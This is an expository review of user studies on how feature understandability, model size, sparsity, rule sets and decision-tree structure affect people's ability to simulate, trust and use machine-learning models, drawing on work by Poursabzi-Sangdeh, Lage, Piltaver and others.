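Even if a sparse model is accurate and fair, people may not understand the features it keeps. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with social workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A Lasso regression with more than 400 features gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20, and the social workers saw how much each feature contributed. Most of their confusion came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation, even though people had chosen all of the features by hand and described them in ordinary language.

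Zytek and colleagues distinguish several properties that a feature may need:

| Property | What it means | A feature without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readable | Uses words or codes that users know | "x12" |
| Human-worded | Uses the phrasing most natural to users | "Gender is male: true" instead of "gender: male" |
| Understandable | Refers to a real quantity that users can reason about | The logarithm of humidity |
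| Meaningful | Users have reason to think it is related to the outcome | Parents' missing birth dates, as a sign of lower risk |
| Trackable | Users can trace it back to the raw data | An estimated value that looks like a real measurement |
| Simulatable | Users can recalculate it from the raw data | "Test grade over time", with no formula |

None of these properties is the same as being predictive. In the abuse data, missing birth dates lowered the predicted risk, but an expert could not see why they should. Combining features into a familiar concept can help, as when teachers see "participation" instead of separate counts of videos watched and homework attempted. But users may also need to know how the concept is calculated. The bank's "lending strength", which reduced the loan model to one coefficient, is readable but not simulatable unless the bank publishes the formula.

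Some users need more data. Surgeons who used a model to predict complications found the average heart rate less useful than the full recording it came from. Security analysts preferred the relevant parts of the original network logs to the features that summarised them. These are lessons from particular projects, not controlled comparisons. Zytek and colleagues also reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found only one that directly measured interpretability with users.

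Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, kept the number of features at five and changed which five the model used. They first asked people to rate every feature on, for example, whether they knew what it measured and could tell a high value from a low one. Each feature received about 30 ratings. They used one dataset, with 19 features for each of 7,043 telephone customers, to predict who would switch companies, and another, with 24 features for each of 55,692 people, to predict who smoked.

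For each dataset, they trained one random forest on the five most predictive features. For another, they took the eight or nine most predictive features and kept the five that people had rated most understandable. In the smoking data, this replaced a liver enzyme and serum creatinine with age and weight, while height, gender and haemoglobin stayed. Accuracy hardly changed:

| | Customers, understandable five | Customers, most predictive five | Smoking, understandable five | Smoking, most predictive five |
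| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average understandability, out of 5 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 3.79 | 3.54 |
| Balanced accuracy | 75.25% | 75.35% | 75.54% | 75.40% |

On the smoking data, keeping only five features may have lowered accuracy much more than the choice of which five did. Random forests with all 24 features averaged 83.1% balanced accuracy, even without tuning. On the customer data, untuned forests with all 19 features averaged 73.3%, so there was no sign that keeping only five lowered accuracy.

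Rossberg and colleagues then turned SHAP values into short written explanations and tested them in two ways. In one test, 59 people rated explanations separately on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations that used the understandable features scored 1.03 points higher for the customer data (p = 0.17) and 0.08 points higher for the smoking data (p = 0.85), but neither difference was statistically significant.

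In the other test, 60 people saw pairs of explanations for the same case and chose the one they understood better. They chose the explanation with the understandable features in 185 of 300 comparisons for the customer data and 200 of 300 for the smoking data. After allowing for differences between participants and cases, the estimated probability of choosing it was 64.5% (95% confidence interval 55.3% to 72.8%) for the customer data and 71.6% (59.3% to 81.3%) for the smoking data.

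People therefore preferred one five-feature explanation to another, a difference that counting features would miss. The study did not test whether people could use the preferred explanation better, for example to predict the model's output. The understandability scale also covers whether a feature is important and fair to use, so people may have preferred an explanation partly because its reasons seemed appropriate, not just because they were clear.

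### Short lists of wrong concepts

A feature with a clear name can still have the wrong value for a particular case. This can happen in concept bottleneck models, which first estimate whether named concepts, such as "black wings", are present in an image and then use those concepts to classify it. Because there may be hundreds of concepts, designers often make the model select only a few for each image.

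*Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) compared the selected concepts with human annotations. In one example, a photo of chaparral (dry shrubland), annotators marked 13 of 102 concepts as present. One method selected 20 concepts, of which 10 were correct, and another selected 54, of which 11 were correct.

To score such models, Panousis and Marcos combine three numbers between 0 and 1. Sparsity (S) is the fraction of concepts that the model leaves out, precision (P) is the fraction of selected concepts that are correct, and accuracy (A) is the fraction of images that the model classifies correctly. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

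Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

A harmonic mean is low if any one of its parts is low, so a model can't make up for wrong concepts by using fewer of them. The results for photos of birds, with 312 possible concepts, show why this matters. Some models took their concept scores from CLIP without further training, and others used a predictor trained on the annotations:

| Concept scores | Selection method | Concepts selected per image | Precision | Accuracy | Clarity |
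| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | Lasso-type penalty | 6 | 18% | 59% | 0.36 |
| CLIP | Random on/off switches | 14 | 20% | 70% | 0.40 |
| Trained predictor | Penalty on the count | 56 | 33% | 74% | 0.54 |
| Trained predictor | Random on/off switches | 12 | 53% | 70% | 0.69 |

The model with the shortest explanations selected about six concepts per image, and on average only about one of them was correct. When the concept scores came from the same source, however, shorter lists were usually more precise. When Panousis and Marcos kept only the predictor's four highest-scoring concepts, 80% were correct, compared with 38% when they kept 64. But classification accuracy fell from 71% with 64 concepts to 23% with four.

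They also asked 50 people to look at the concepts selected for 30 images each and judge whether the model had classified the image correctly. The answers ranged from −2 (almost sure it was wrong) to 2 (almost sure it was right), and the average for each model served as a measure of trust. Across eight models, trust correlated with Clarity at 0.97, precision at 0.94, sparsity at 0.63 and accuracy at −0.47. The correlations with sparsity and accuracy were not statistically significant.

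When Panousis and Marcos left sparsity out of the Clarity formula, the correlation with trust was still 0.97, and eight models are too few to show that Clarity is better than precision alone. Much of the correlation probably reflects the gap between the two sources of concept scores, since average trust was 0.79 for models with the trained predictor and −0.03 for those with CLIP. Trusting a model is also different from judging correctly when it is right.

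## Are linear models with fewer features easier for people to use?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) compared a small linear model with a larger one in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not choose them afterwards to fit the results.

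They measured three abilities that people often lump together as understanding a model:

- Simulating the model means predicting its output. The measure is how far a person's guess of the model's prediction is from the actual prediction.
- Following the model means using its prediction when it is better than one's own judgement. The measure is how far the person's own price estimate is from the prediction.
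- Catching an error means moving away from the prediction when it is badly wrong. The measure is the same distance, but here a larger one is usually better.

A person can simulate a model correctly and still fail to notice its errors. For example, someone might work out that the model will price an apartment at 1.5 million dollars, then accept that price even though it is absurd.

### The apartment experiments

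The smaller model had two features:

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million. The larger model had these same three numbers, plus coefficients for bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices.

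Each of the four groups of participants saw either the two-feature or the eight-feature model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues picked ordinary apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions were identical. All groups saw the same apartments, with the same predictions and all eight feature values. Only the presentation of the model varied, so no group had the advantage of a more accurate model.

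This control also limits what we can learn from the experiments about removing inputs. People with the two-feature model could still see the six features it didn't use, whereas a bank that drops a feature from its data would usually drop it from the screen too. The design also rules out any loss of accuracy, which is often the main drawback of a smaller model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants from the United States, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They practised on ten apartments, for which they learned the real prices. They then went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group worked without a model. These are the average results, in dollars, for the first ten of the twelve, which were ordinary apartments:

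| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the prediction | Error of own estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two features, visible coefficients | 132,000 | 155,000 | 233,000 |
| Eight features, visible coefficients | 261,000 | 164,000 | 248,000 |
| Two features, hidden coefficients | 206,000 | 144,000 | 232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden coefficients | 239,000 | 151,000 | 234,000 |
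| No model | – | – | 331,000 |

### Simulating the model

As expected, people simulated the two-feature model with visible coefficients best (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001, compared with the other three groups), but their guesses were still off by 132,000 dollars on average. Anyone who did the arithmetic would have been within 50,000 dollars of the rounded prediction, which means that many people were estimating instead of calculating.

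The table shows that how accurately people simulated a model depended on both the number of features and whether the coefficients were visible. Going from eight features to two reduced their error by $129,000 when the coefficients were visible, but by only $33,000 when they were hidden. Showing the coefficients reduced the error by $74,000 for the two-feature model but increased it by $22,000 for the eight-feature model.

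The 2021 version of the paper tests each change using an F value, which is larger when the differences between groups are large relative to the variation within them. The F value was 119.5 for the number of features, 12.6 for transparency (whether the coefficients were visible), and 41.5 for the interaction between the two. On this outcome, the number of features mattered more than transparency, and the results support the assumption that small linear models are easier to understand.

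A pilot study suggests that people can also learn a small, visible model by using it. Participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those using the two-feature model with visible coefficients made first estimates that were closer to its predictions (p < 0.001). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the coefficients, such as $350,000 for a bathroom, from earlier apartments.

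### Following the model

Being able to simulate the model did not lead people to follow it more closely. The registered comparison was between the two-feature model with visible coefficients and the eight-feature model with hidden ones. People's own estimates were $155,000 away from the first model's prediction and $151,000 away from the second's, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.5).

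People would have made more accurate predictions if they had followed the models more closely. Both models had an average error of about 180,000 dollars on these ten apartments, while people who used them had errors of 232,000 to 248,000 dollars. People with no model did much worse, so the models helped, but which of the four presentations the models' users saw made little difference.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients reported more confidence in its predictions than those given the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they didn't follow the predictions more closely, and the difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

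The registered comparison changes both the number of features and whether the coefficients are visible, so the two effects could cancel out. The first experiment shows signs of this. Showing the coefficients moved people's estimates about $12,000 further from the prediction on average (p = 0.016). Using two features instead of eight moved them about $8,000 closer, but this effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

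The researchers ran Experiment 2 to check whether the results were due to New York's unusually high prices. They divided the prices by ten, to match typical American ones, and recruited 750 new people. The pattern was nearly the same. People who simulated the two-feature model with visible coefficients were off by 12,000 dollars on average, compared with 20,000 to 26,000 for the other groups. Again, people followed this model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature model (p = 0.63).

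Experiment 3, with 1,000 new people, used a different measure of following. A person whose estimate ends up close to the prediction may have been persuaded by the model, or may have had the same price in mind all along. To tell these apart, the researchers asked for estimates of all twelve apartments before introducing the model, and then let people revise them. If u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ is the revised one and m is the model's prediction, the weight of advice is

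|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Someone who first estimates 1.0 million, sees a prediction of 1.4 million and moves to 1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Moving all the way to 1.4 million would give a weight of 1.

People gave an average weight of 0.64 to the two-feature model with visible coefficients and 0.60 to the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.2). Taken separately, however, visible coefficients did increase the weight people gave to the model (p = 0.001). The average was 0.64 for both models with visible coefficients, compared with 0.55 for the hidden two-feature model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-feature model. The number of features again had no significant effect (p = 0.15).

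Showing the coefficients made people follow the model slightly less in the first experiment and slightly more in the third. The number of features had no detectable effect in any of the experiments. A fifth group in experiment 3 was told that the predictions came from a human expert, and gave them about as much weight as people gave to the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients.

People could see that the two-feature model ignored most of the information on the screen, and nobody told them that the other six features would hardly improve its accuracy. This may have offset the advantage of its simplicity. In a related situation, which psychologists call the broken leg problem, a model may be good at predicting how often people go to the cinema, but we should overrule it for someone who has just broken a leg. The eight-feature model's weakness was a negative coefficient for the total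 number of rooms, which people may have taken for a mistake. It was negative because of correlations between features, as with the coefficient for weight in the model of children's ages.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared the eight-feature model with visible coefficients to the other three. They chose this comparison after seeing in the results that this model seemed to do worst, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparisons. In both of the first two experiments, the people who saw this model were worst at simulating it, followed it least and made the least accurate estimates of their own. These differences were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was small. In the first experiment, it was at most about $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average price. The results suggest that a designer who can't avoid many coefficients might do better to hide them until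 someone asks for them, but the experiments did not test this.

### Catching a large error

The last two apartments in the first experiment were unusual, and the models priced them too high because they added a large amount for each bathroom. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million and the eight-feature model at $1.10 million. The other was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which both models priced at about $1.5 million.

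The researchers had expected people to notice these mistakes more easily if they could see the coefficients, but the opposite happened. For the invented apartment, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's price (p = 0.003). With the two-feature model, the average estimate was $1.48 million when the coefficients were visible and $1.36 million when they were hidden. With the eight-feature model, the averages were $1.38 million and $1.25 million. For the real apartment, people who saw the coefficients also made larger errors than those who did not (p < 0.001), and people with no model made the smallest errors.

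The same effect appeared for the invented apartment in experiment 2 (p < 0.001) but not in experiment 3 (p = 0.85). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two reasons for this. The first is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number you have just seen. In the first two experiments, the screen showed people their own guess of the model's prediction while they gave their final estimate. Those who could simulate the model well had guessed a price that was much too high, and may have stayed near it. In experiment 3, the screen showed their own first estimate instead.

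The second reason is information overload. People who saw the coefficients may have overlooked the odd layout because the coefficients took up their attention. In experiment 3, participants had already considered every apartment before any coefficients appeared.

Experiment 4 tested this account with 800 new people. It removed the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, so that nobody could anchor on that guess, and it used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a notice in red beside each unusual apartment, which pointed out the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. The researchers used the invented apartment again, along with a more extreme one that fitted three bathrooms into 350 square feet. These were the average estimates, in millions of dollars:

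| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's prediction | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Visible coefficients, no notice | 1.43 | 1.03 |
| Hidden coefficients, no notice | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| Visible coefficients, notice | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Hidden coefficients, notice | 1.27 | 0.84 |

Without the notice, people again stayed closer to the model's price when they could see the coefficients, by about $110,000 for each apartment. With the notice, the gap disappeared for the first apartment (p = 0.996) and shrank to a statistically insignificant $50,000 for the second (p = 0.10). A one-line warning about an unusual case removed most of the harm from showing the coefficients, and it also improved the estimates of people who could not see them.

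The result fits the overload account but does not establish it, because the experiments did not measure what people paid attention to. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model, which has only three numbers to read, stayed closer to the wrong price than people who saw the longer list. Overload alone would predict the opposite. Some people may instead have noticed the three bathrooms but accepted the price because the coefficient seemed to justify it. A notice telling them to consider the layout would have corrected that mistake too.

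It is also unclear whether having fewer features affected people's ability to catch the error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw no strong effect in the first three experiments, so they used only one model in the fourth. However, their statistical tables for the invented apartment show that the number of features made a significant difference in experiments 2 (p = 0.04) and 3 (p = 0.001), though not in experiment 1 (p = 0.29). In experiment 2, people with the two-feature model stayed closer to the wrong price. Fewer features therefore didn't help people catch this mistake, and may have made it harder to catch.

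Visible coefficients still help someone who is looking for errors. The researchers read the coefficients, saw that 350,000 dollars was too much for an extra bathroom, and invented apartments that the model would overprice. They had time and a reason to look for a weakness, whereas the participants were estimating a price and had no warning that anything was wrong.

All these participants were laypeople using linear models in short sessions. Doctors or loan officers who use the same model every day might learn to spot its typical mistakes and might be better at noticing unusual cases.

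### Choosing the more accurate model

A person who can simulate a model may still not know whether it predicts well. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people on Mechanical Turk to choose which of two models would predict the prices of Airbnb listings more accurately. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, and the New York model was more accurate.

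Each person made ten choices. For each choice, they saw both models' predictions and errors for one listing, and a bar chart of each model's most important features. The charts showed between 1 and 19 features. The study therefore varied the length of the explanation, not the number of features in the model, as when a bank shows only the top few features.

Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features shown affected people's choices. They estimated an effect of 0.02 on the log-odds scale used in logistic regression, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. This interval includes zero, but it does not rule out an effect. If the estimate is for each additional feature, the effect of going from 1 feature to 19 is 18 times as large. Someone who would choose correctly half the time with one feature could then be right between about 37% and 75% of the time with 19.

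The experiment also varied where the numbers in the charts came from. One group saw coefficients from a ridge regression, and another saw coefficients from a Lasso regression. A third group saw SHAP values for a more complex model, and the last saw random numbers as a placebo.

There were two versions of the data. The "dense" version had 19 numerical features. The "sparse" version had eight more, six of them categories converted into columns of zeros and ones. "Sparse" here describes data with many zeros, so the sparse version had more features than the dense one. These are the percentages of correct choices:

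| Source of the chart | Dense data | Sparse data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Random numbers don't indicate which model is better, so people who saw them should have been right about half the time. This was true on the dense data, but on the sparse data they were right 60.2% of the time, more often than people who saw real coefficients from either regression. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, although the instructions warned against relying on this. That rule gives the right answer for five of the ten dense examples and six of the ten sparse ones, which almost exactly matches how often people were right. They call this explanation a speculation that needs its own experiment.

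We can therefore learn little about an explanation from a 60% success rate unless we know what people would have scored without it. Compared with the placebo, SHAP raised the success rate by about 9 percentage points on the sparse data and 3 on the dense data, while the ridge coefficients lowered it on the sparse data. Some choices were also harder than others. On the dense data, the two ridge models had nearly equal test scores (0.448 and 0.440), so neither was much better. For SHAP on the sparse data, the scores were 0.648 and 0.286.

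These results don't contradict the apartment experiments, because the tasks differ. People can simulate a linear model using only its coefficients and some arithmetic, and each feature adds a step. To judge which model is better, they have to know something about Airbnb prices and decide whether a model relies on sensible features. A longer list of features gives them more to read, but it may also include one that looks wrong. Dinu and colleagues accept the earlier findings about simulation, but question whether being able to simulate a model is a good proxy for interpretability in general.

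### Counting visual chunks

The number of features may be the wrong measure even of how easy a model is to read. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) argue that a reader can learn more from one curved graph than from several straight-line weights, without finding it harder to take in. Their method simplifies a generalised additive model (GAM) by smoothing some of its curves, straightening others and removing the features that matter least. The reader sees the remaining curves as line graphs and all the straight-line effects together in one bar chart.

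To decide how far to simplify, Abdul and colleagues estimate cognitive load, the mental effort that the charts require. They start from research on how people read graphs, which found that a line takes longer to understand when its direction reverses. Each stretch between reversals counts as one visual chunk, so a curve with a single peak has two. The load is proportional to

chunks in curved graphs + α × straight-line graphs + β × bars

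where α and β are the loads of a straight-line graph and a bar, relative to one chunk of a curve. Features that the charts leave out add nothing.

Suppose one model has five features, all with straight-line effects, and another has two, one with a single-peaked curve and one with a straight-line effect. Their loads are 5β and 2 + β, so the five-feature model is easier to read if β is less than a half, meaning that a bar takes less than half the effort of a piece of curve.

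Abdul and colleagues estimated these weights from the time people took to read and memorise charts. In a study of 398 users, they then compared their charts with those of sparse linear models and ordinary GAMs. They report that their method can lower cognitive load without losing accuracy, or raise accuracy without adding load. According to NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI*, an article from the researchers' university, the study also tested how well people remembered the explanations and applied them to new cases.

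The method lets a designer choose the level of effort directly, whereas the designer of a sparse linear model can choose only the number of features. But it considers only what is displayed, so it assigns the same effort to a familiar feature such as age as to an obscure one with the same curve. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) also explores the idea that reversals make a curve harder to read, and examines how the number of peaks and troughs, among other visual properties, relates to the cognitive load people perceive.

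### Real and simulated users

Testing every possible number of features on people would be expensive. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) propose running some of these tests on simulated users first. They built their simulation from two studies with people, and the human results need to be kept separate from the simulated ones.

In the first study, 20 university students thought aloud while they predicted a model's output, such as whether it would rate a wine as high or low quality. They saw five features of each case and, depending on the condition, either no explanation, the importance of each feature, or attributions that also gave the direction of each feature's effect. Without an explanation, students narrowed the five features down to a smaller set. With attributions, they all came to weigh the bars for one answer against the bars for the other. Many looked only at the largest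 bars unless the result was close, so people may shorten explanations on their own.

The second study had 335 online participants and three datasets. People generally predicted the model's output significantly better with attributions than with no explanation. Those who had practised with explanations also did better after the researchers took the explanations away. Every case in both studies had five features, so neither study shows whether people do better with fewer.

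The simulation, called CoAX, represents a user as someone who remembers earlier cases, gradually forgets them, and predicts a new case from the most similar ones. Other versions add strategies that the students described, such as adding up attributions. Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted the simulation to the 335 participants, and its average scores in each condition closely matched theirs (r = 0.988).

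How well CoAX fits individuals is less certain. It predicted their answers better than three ordinary machine-learning models did, but it also has more adjustable parameters. CoAX did slightly better on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, when people saw no explanation or only importance. When they saw attributions, two of the ordinary models did better, scoring 21.3 and 22.3 against 25.7 for CoAX (lower is better).

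Bin Rawshan and colleagues then ran 100 simulated users in each condition and varied the number of features from one to nine. On the wine data, simulated users with no explanation made more mistakes as the number of features grew. Importance scores reduced this effect, and simulated users with attributions became more accurate as features were added. If real people behaved the same way, cutting features would help people with no explanation but could hurt people with a good one.

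This last experiment had no human participants, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues present its results as hypotheses for studies with real users. The attribution results call for particular caution because the simulated users kept the same mix of strategies and abilities whether they had one feature or nine, and those with attributions could add up every bar. Real people might skip the small bars, lose track of the total or give up. In the apartment experiments, people had to work out the price themselves from the coefficients, and they were about twice as far off with eight visible coefficients as with two.

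## Are smaller rule sets and decision trees easier for people to use?

People applying a linear model have to use every feature for each prediction, and in the apartment experiments they were much worse at this with eight features than with two. They can skip most of a rule set or decision tree, so a larger one doesn't always make a particular prediction more work. In the experiments with rule sets and trees, people were generally slower with larger models, but how much slower depended on what had been added and whether they needed it.

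### Lines, terms and named concepts

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments on rule sets, each with 150 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. The rules were about imaginary aliens, so participants could not answer from prior knowledge. Three experiments used rules about which foods an alien wanted in different circumstances, and the other three used rules about which medicines suited its symptoms. Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand so they could change one property at a time.

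Each participant took part in one experiment and did three tasks:

- Simulation: choose a food or medicine that the rules recommend for this alien.
- Verification: decide whether a given recommendation agrees with the rules.
- Counterfactual: decide whether the recommendation would become right or wrong if one fact about the alien changed.

For each topic, one experiment varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each rule's output (2 or 5). Another varied how many times the same input conditions recurred (two to five). The third varied the number of cognitive chunks (1, 3 or 5), here meaning concepts defined from several conditions, and whether the chunks had names. For example, a bank could define "over-indebted" on a separate line as having more than $15,000 of debt and less than $5,000 in the account, then use that name in its rules. Or it could write both conditions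 into every rule that needs them.

After excluding people who failed the practice questions, each experiment had between 52 and 70 participants. These are the estimated effects on the time people took to answer correctly, in seconds:

| Change to the rule set | Medicines | Foods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
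| Concepts left inside the rules, not named separately | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| Input conditions repeated once more | +1.9 | +0.9 |

The two effects of concepts were statistically significant for both topics. The effects of lines and output terms were significant for only one topic, and the effect of repetition was not significant for either. Going from two lines to ten would add about 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one concept to five would add about 24 seconds.

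However, participants had to work through every concept to reach the answer, while they could skim past lines that did not apply to their alien. This may partly explain the difference between one second for a line and six for a concept.

In Lage and colleagues' study, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster with fewer, longer lines than with named concepts defined on separate lines. The researchers had expected named concepts to save time, because they make the rules shorter. But readers have to find a name's definition on another line and then return to the rule. The researchers suggest that the extra lines also made the rules harder to scan, and that highlighting the relevant terms might help.

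This result suggests that grouping features into concepts can fail to simplify an explanation, mainly when the concepts are unfamiliar. The participants were meeting each concept for the first time, whereas a loan officer already knows what "over-indebted" means. Lage and colleagues cite an earlier study by Schmid and others in which concepts that people recognised sometimes made simulation faster.

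None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy, but people may not always be able to use ten rules as accurately as two. The study told participants to put accuracy before speed, and had already used practice questions to screen out people who struggled with the task. In pilot studies, accuracy was much lower when people had to answer quickly, so the extra time that more complex rules take could lead to mistakes when people are in a hurry.

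The type of question affected accuracy more clearly than the rules did. People were significantly less accurate on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, and in the experiments on length they took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer them. Going from two lines to ten added less time than that. People probably had to simulate the original case before they could consider the change.

Participants also rated how hard each rule set was to use, on a five-point scale. Each extra line raised the difficulty rating by 0.05 points, while each extra concept raised it by about 0.2. These ratings may partly reflect pay, since participants who finished sooner earned more per hour.

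### The path matters more than the tree

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, separated the size of a decision tree from the length of the path a person follows for one prediction. Their survey had 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles. Of the 69 respondents, 52 answered every question, including 26 students and 19 experts in data mining.

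For each question, they recorded the "question depth", the number of tests on the path to the deepest leaf a person must reach to answer it. If someone has to classify a crow and the tree first tests whether the animal has feathers, the question depth may be 1 even in a large tree.

Greater question depth significantly increased the time people took to classify animals in 13 of 18 comparisons and the difficulty they reported in 16 of 18. The trees in each comparison had the same number of leaves and the same number of branches at each test. Adding leaves also slowed people down, but only when the question was not trivial, and the evidence for this was generally weaker. Neither change affected accuracy on this task, which was 98%.

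The number of leaves mattered more when people had to look beyond one path. In one task, they searched a tree for an unusual property of a class, such as a bird's inability to fly. Only 73% of the answers were correct overall, 89% among experts and 64% among students.

When people judged whole trees, the average difficulty rating across eleven trees had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, but only 0.57 with depth. The leaf count is therefore a good guide to how difficult a small tree looks, though question depth is a better guide to how long one classification takes. Piltaver and colleagues caution against extending their results to much larger trees.

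They conclude that a tree should deal with the most common and most important cases near the top. One of the measures they propose adds up the depths of the leaves, with a weight for each leaf:

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Here dᵢ is the depth of leaf i, and the weight wᵢ can be the share of cases that end there. Suppose a bank has two trees with eight leaves each. The first is balanced, so every applicant goes through three tests. The second is a chain in which each test either settles the case or leads to the next, so its leaves have depths 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7. With equal weights of 1, the balanced tree scores 24 and the chain scores 35. But suppose 70% of applicants leave the chain at the first test, 20% at the second, and the rest spread evenly over the other six leaves. Weighted by these shares, the chain scores 1.6 and the balanced tree scores 3. The chain is quicker for most applicants,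 although a few go through seven tests.

Piltaver and colleagues also showed people pairs of trees and asked which was more comprehensible. On a scale where 3 means "much more comprehensible" and 0 means no difference, these were the average preferences:

| Preferred version | Alternative | Average preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagram with colours and pie charts | Plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
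| Meaningful names for features and classes | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Simpler branches on the left | Random order | 0.56 |

Drawing the tree as a diagram made a bigger difference than removing six of its ten leaves. Each row comes from a single pair of trees, so the exact order of the improvements is uncertain. But a designer who counts only leaves would miss three of these four improvements.

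The choice between a tree, a table and a list of rules can matter too. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared these formats. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students who had never used any of them. The students classified cases, checked statements against a model, and decided whether two models were equivalent, while the researchers measured accuracy, time and confidence.

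The results favoured decision tables in which every case matches exactly one entry. A table can take up more space than a tree that gives the same answers, because it lists the combinations of conditions in full, so the most compact format was not necessarily the easiest to use. Piltaver and colleagues cite the experiment as agreeing with their own finding that larger trees are harder to understand.

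### Counting the operations

If the work for one prediction matters more than the size of the model, we could measure that work directly. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* does this by counting the operations needed for one input. At each test in a decision tree, the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and makes a comparison. That is three operations per test, plus two at the end. In one tree, an input that goes through five tests needs 17 operations, and one that goes through ten needs 32.

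For decision trees, this count is the path length on a different scale, but it also applies to other kinds of model. Slack, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people and analysed the answers of 930 who passed an attention check and confirmed that they had tried to answer correctly. Each person used a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, all trained on artificial data with two, three or five features.

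People first worked out a model's yes-or-no output for one input. They then said what the output would be after a small change to that input, without space to repeat the whole calculation. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

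Guessing would give the right answer half the time. People did not do significantly better than that on questions about the neural network with a changed input. Some took more than 30 minutes to simulate a network. The researchers had already dropped a plan to use ten features because people in the pilot studies took too long.

People took longer when a model needed more operations, as the researchers had predicted. The abstract reports that accuracy fell as operations increased, but the trend was clear only for decision trees. The logistic regressions and neural networks covered a narrower range of operation counts, which may have hidden an effect. Their counts also did not overlap, so we can't tell whether people found the networks harder because they needed more operations or for some other reason.

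An operation count also gives every operation the same weight. A person can see at a glance whether 23 is more than 20, but multiplying −218 by 0.2 takes more effort and leaves more room for error. We would need to weight these operations differently before using the count to compare a tree with a linear model.

### Letting people guide the search

A designer can ask people to try out models during training instead of choosing a measure in advance. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) looked for accurate decision trees that people could simulate quickly. They used two datasets, one about which mushrooms are poisonous and one about which people earn more than $50,000 a year.

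Testing hundreds of trees on people would take too long, so the method limits the number of tests:

1. Train many trees with different settings and keep those above a minimum accuracy, here 95% for mushrooms and 80% for income.
2. Ask people to work out one tree's predictions for a few cases, and record how long they take.
3. Estimate the response time for every untested tree from the results for similar trees, along with the uncertainty of each estimate.
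4. Test the tree with the lowest value of estimated time minus uncertainty, and repeat.

Subtracting the uncertainty allows unfamiliar kinds of tree to be tested, since people might be able to simulate one of them quickly. After ten rounds, people simulated the chosen trees faster than the early ones. In a separate check, one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster, which suggests that practice explained little of the improvement.

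Lage and colleagues recorded four measures of tree size at each round of the search: the number of nodes, the average path length, the number of features in the tree, and the average number of different features on a path. The search itself did not use any size measure. It settled on a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom data, and on one with the fewest features for the income data.

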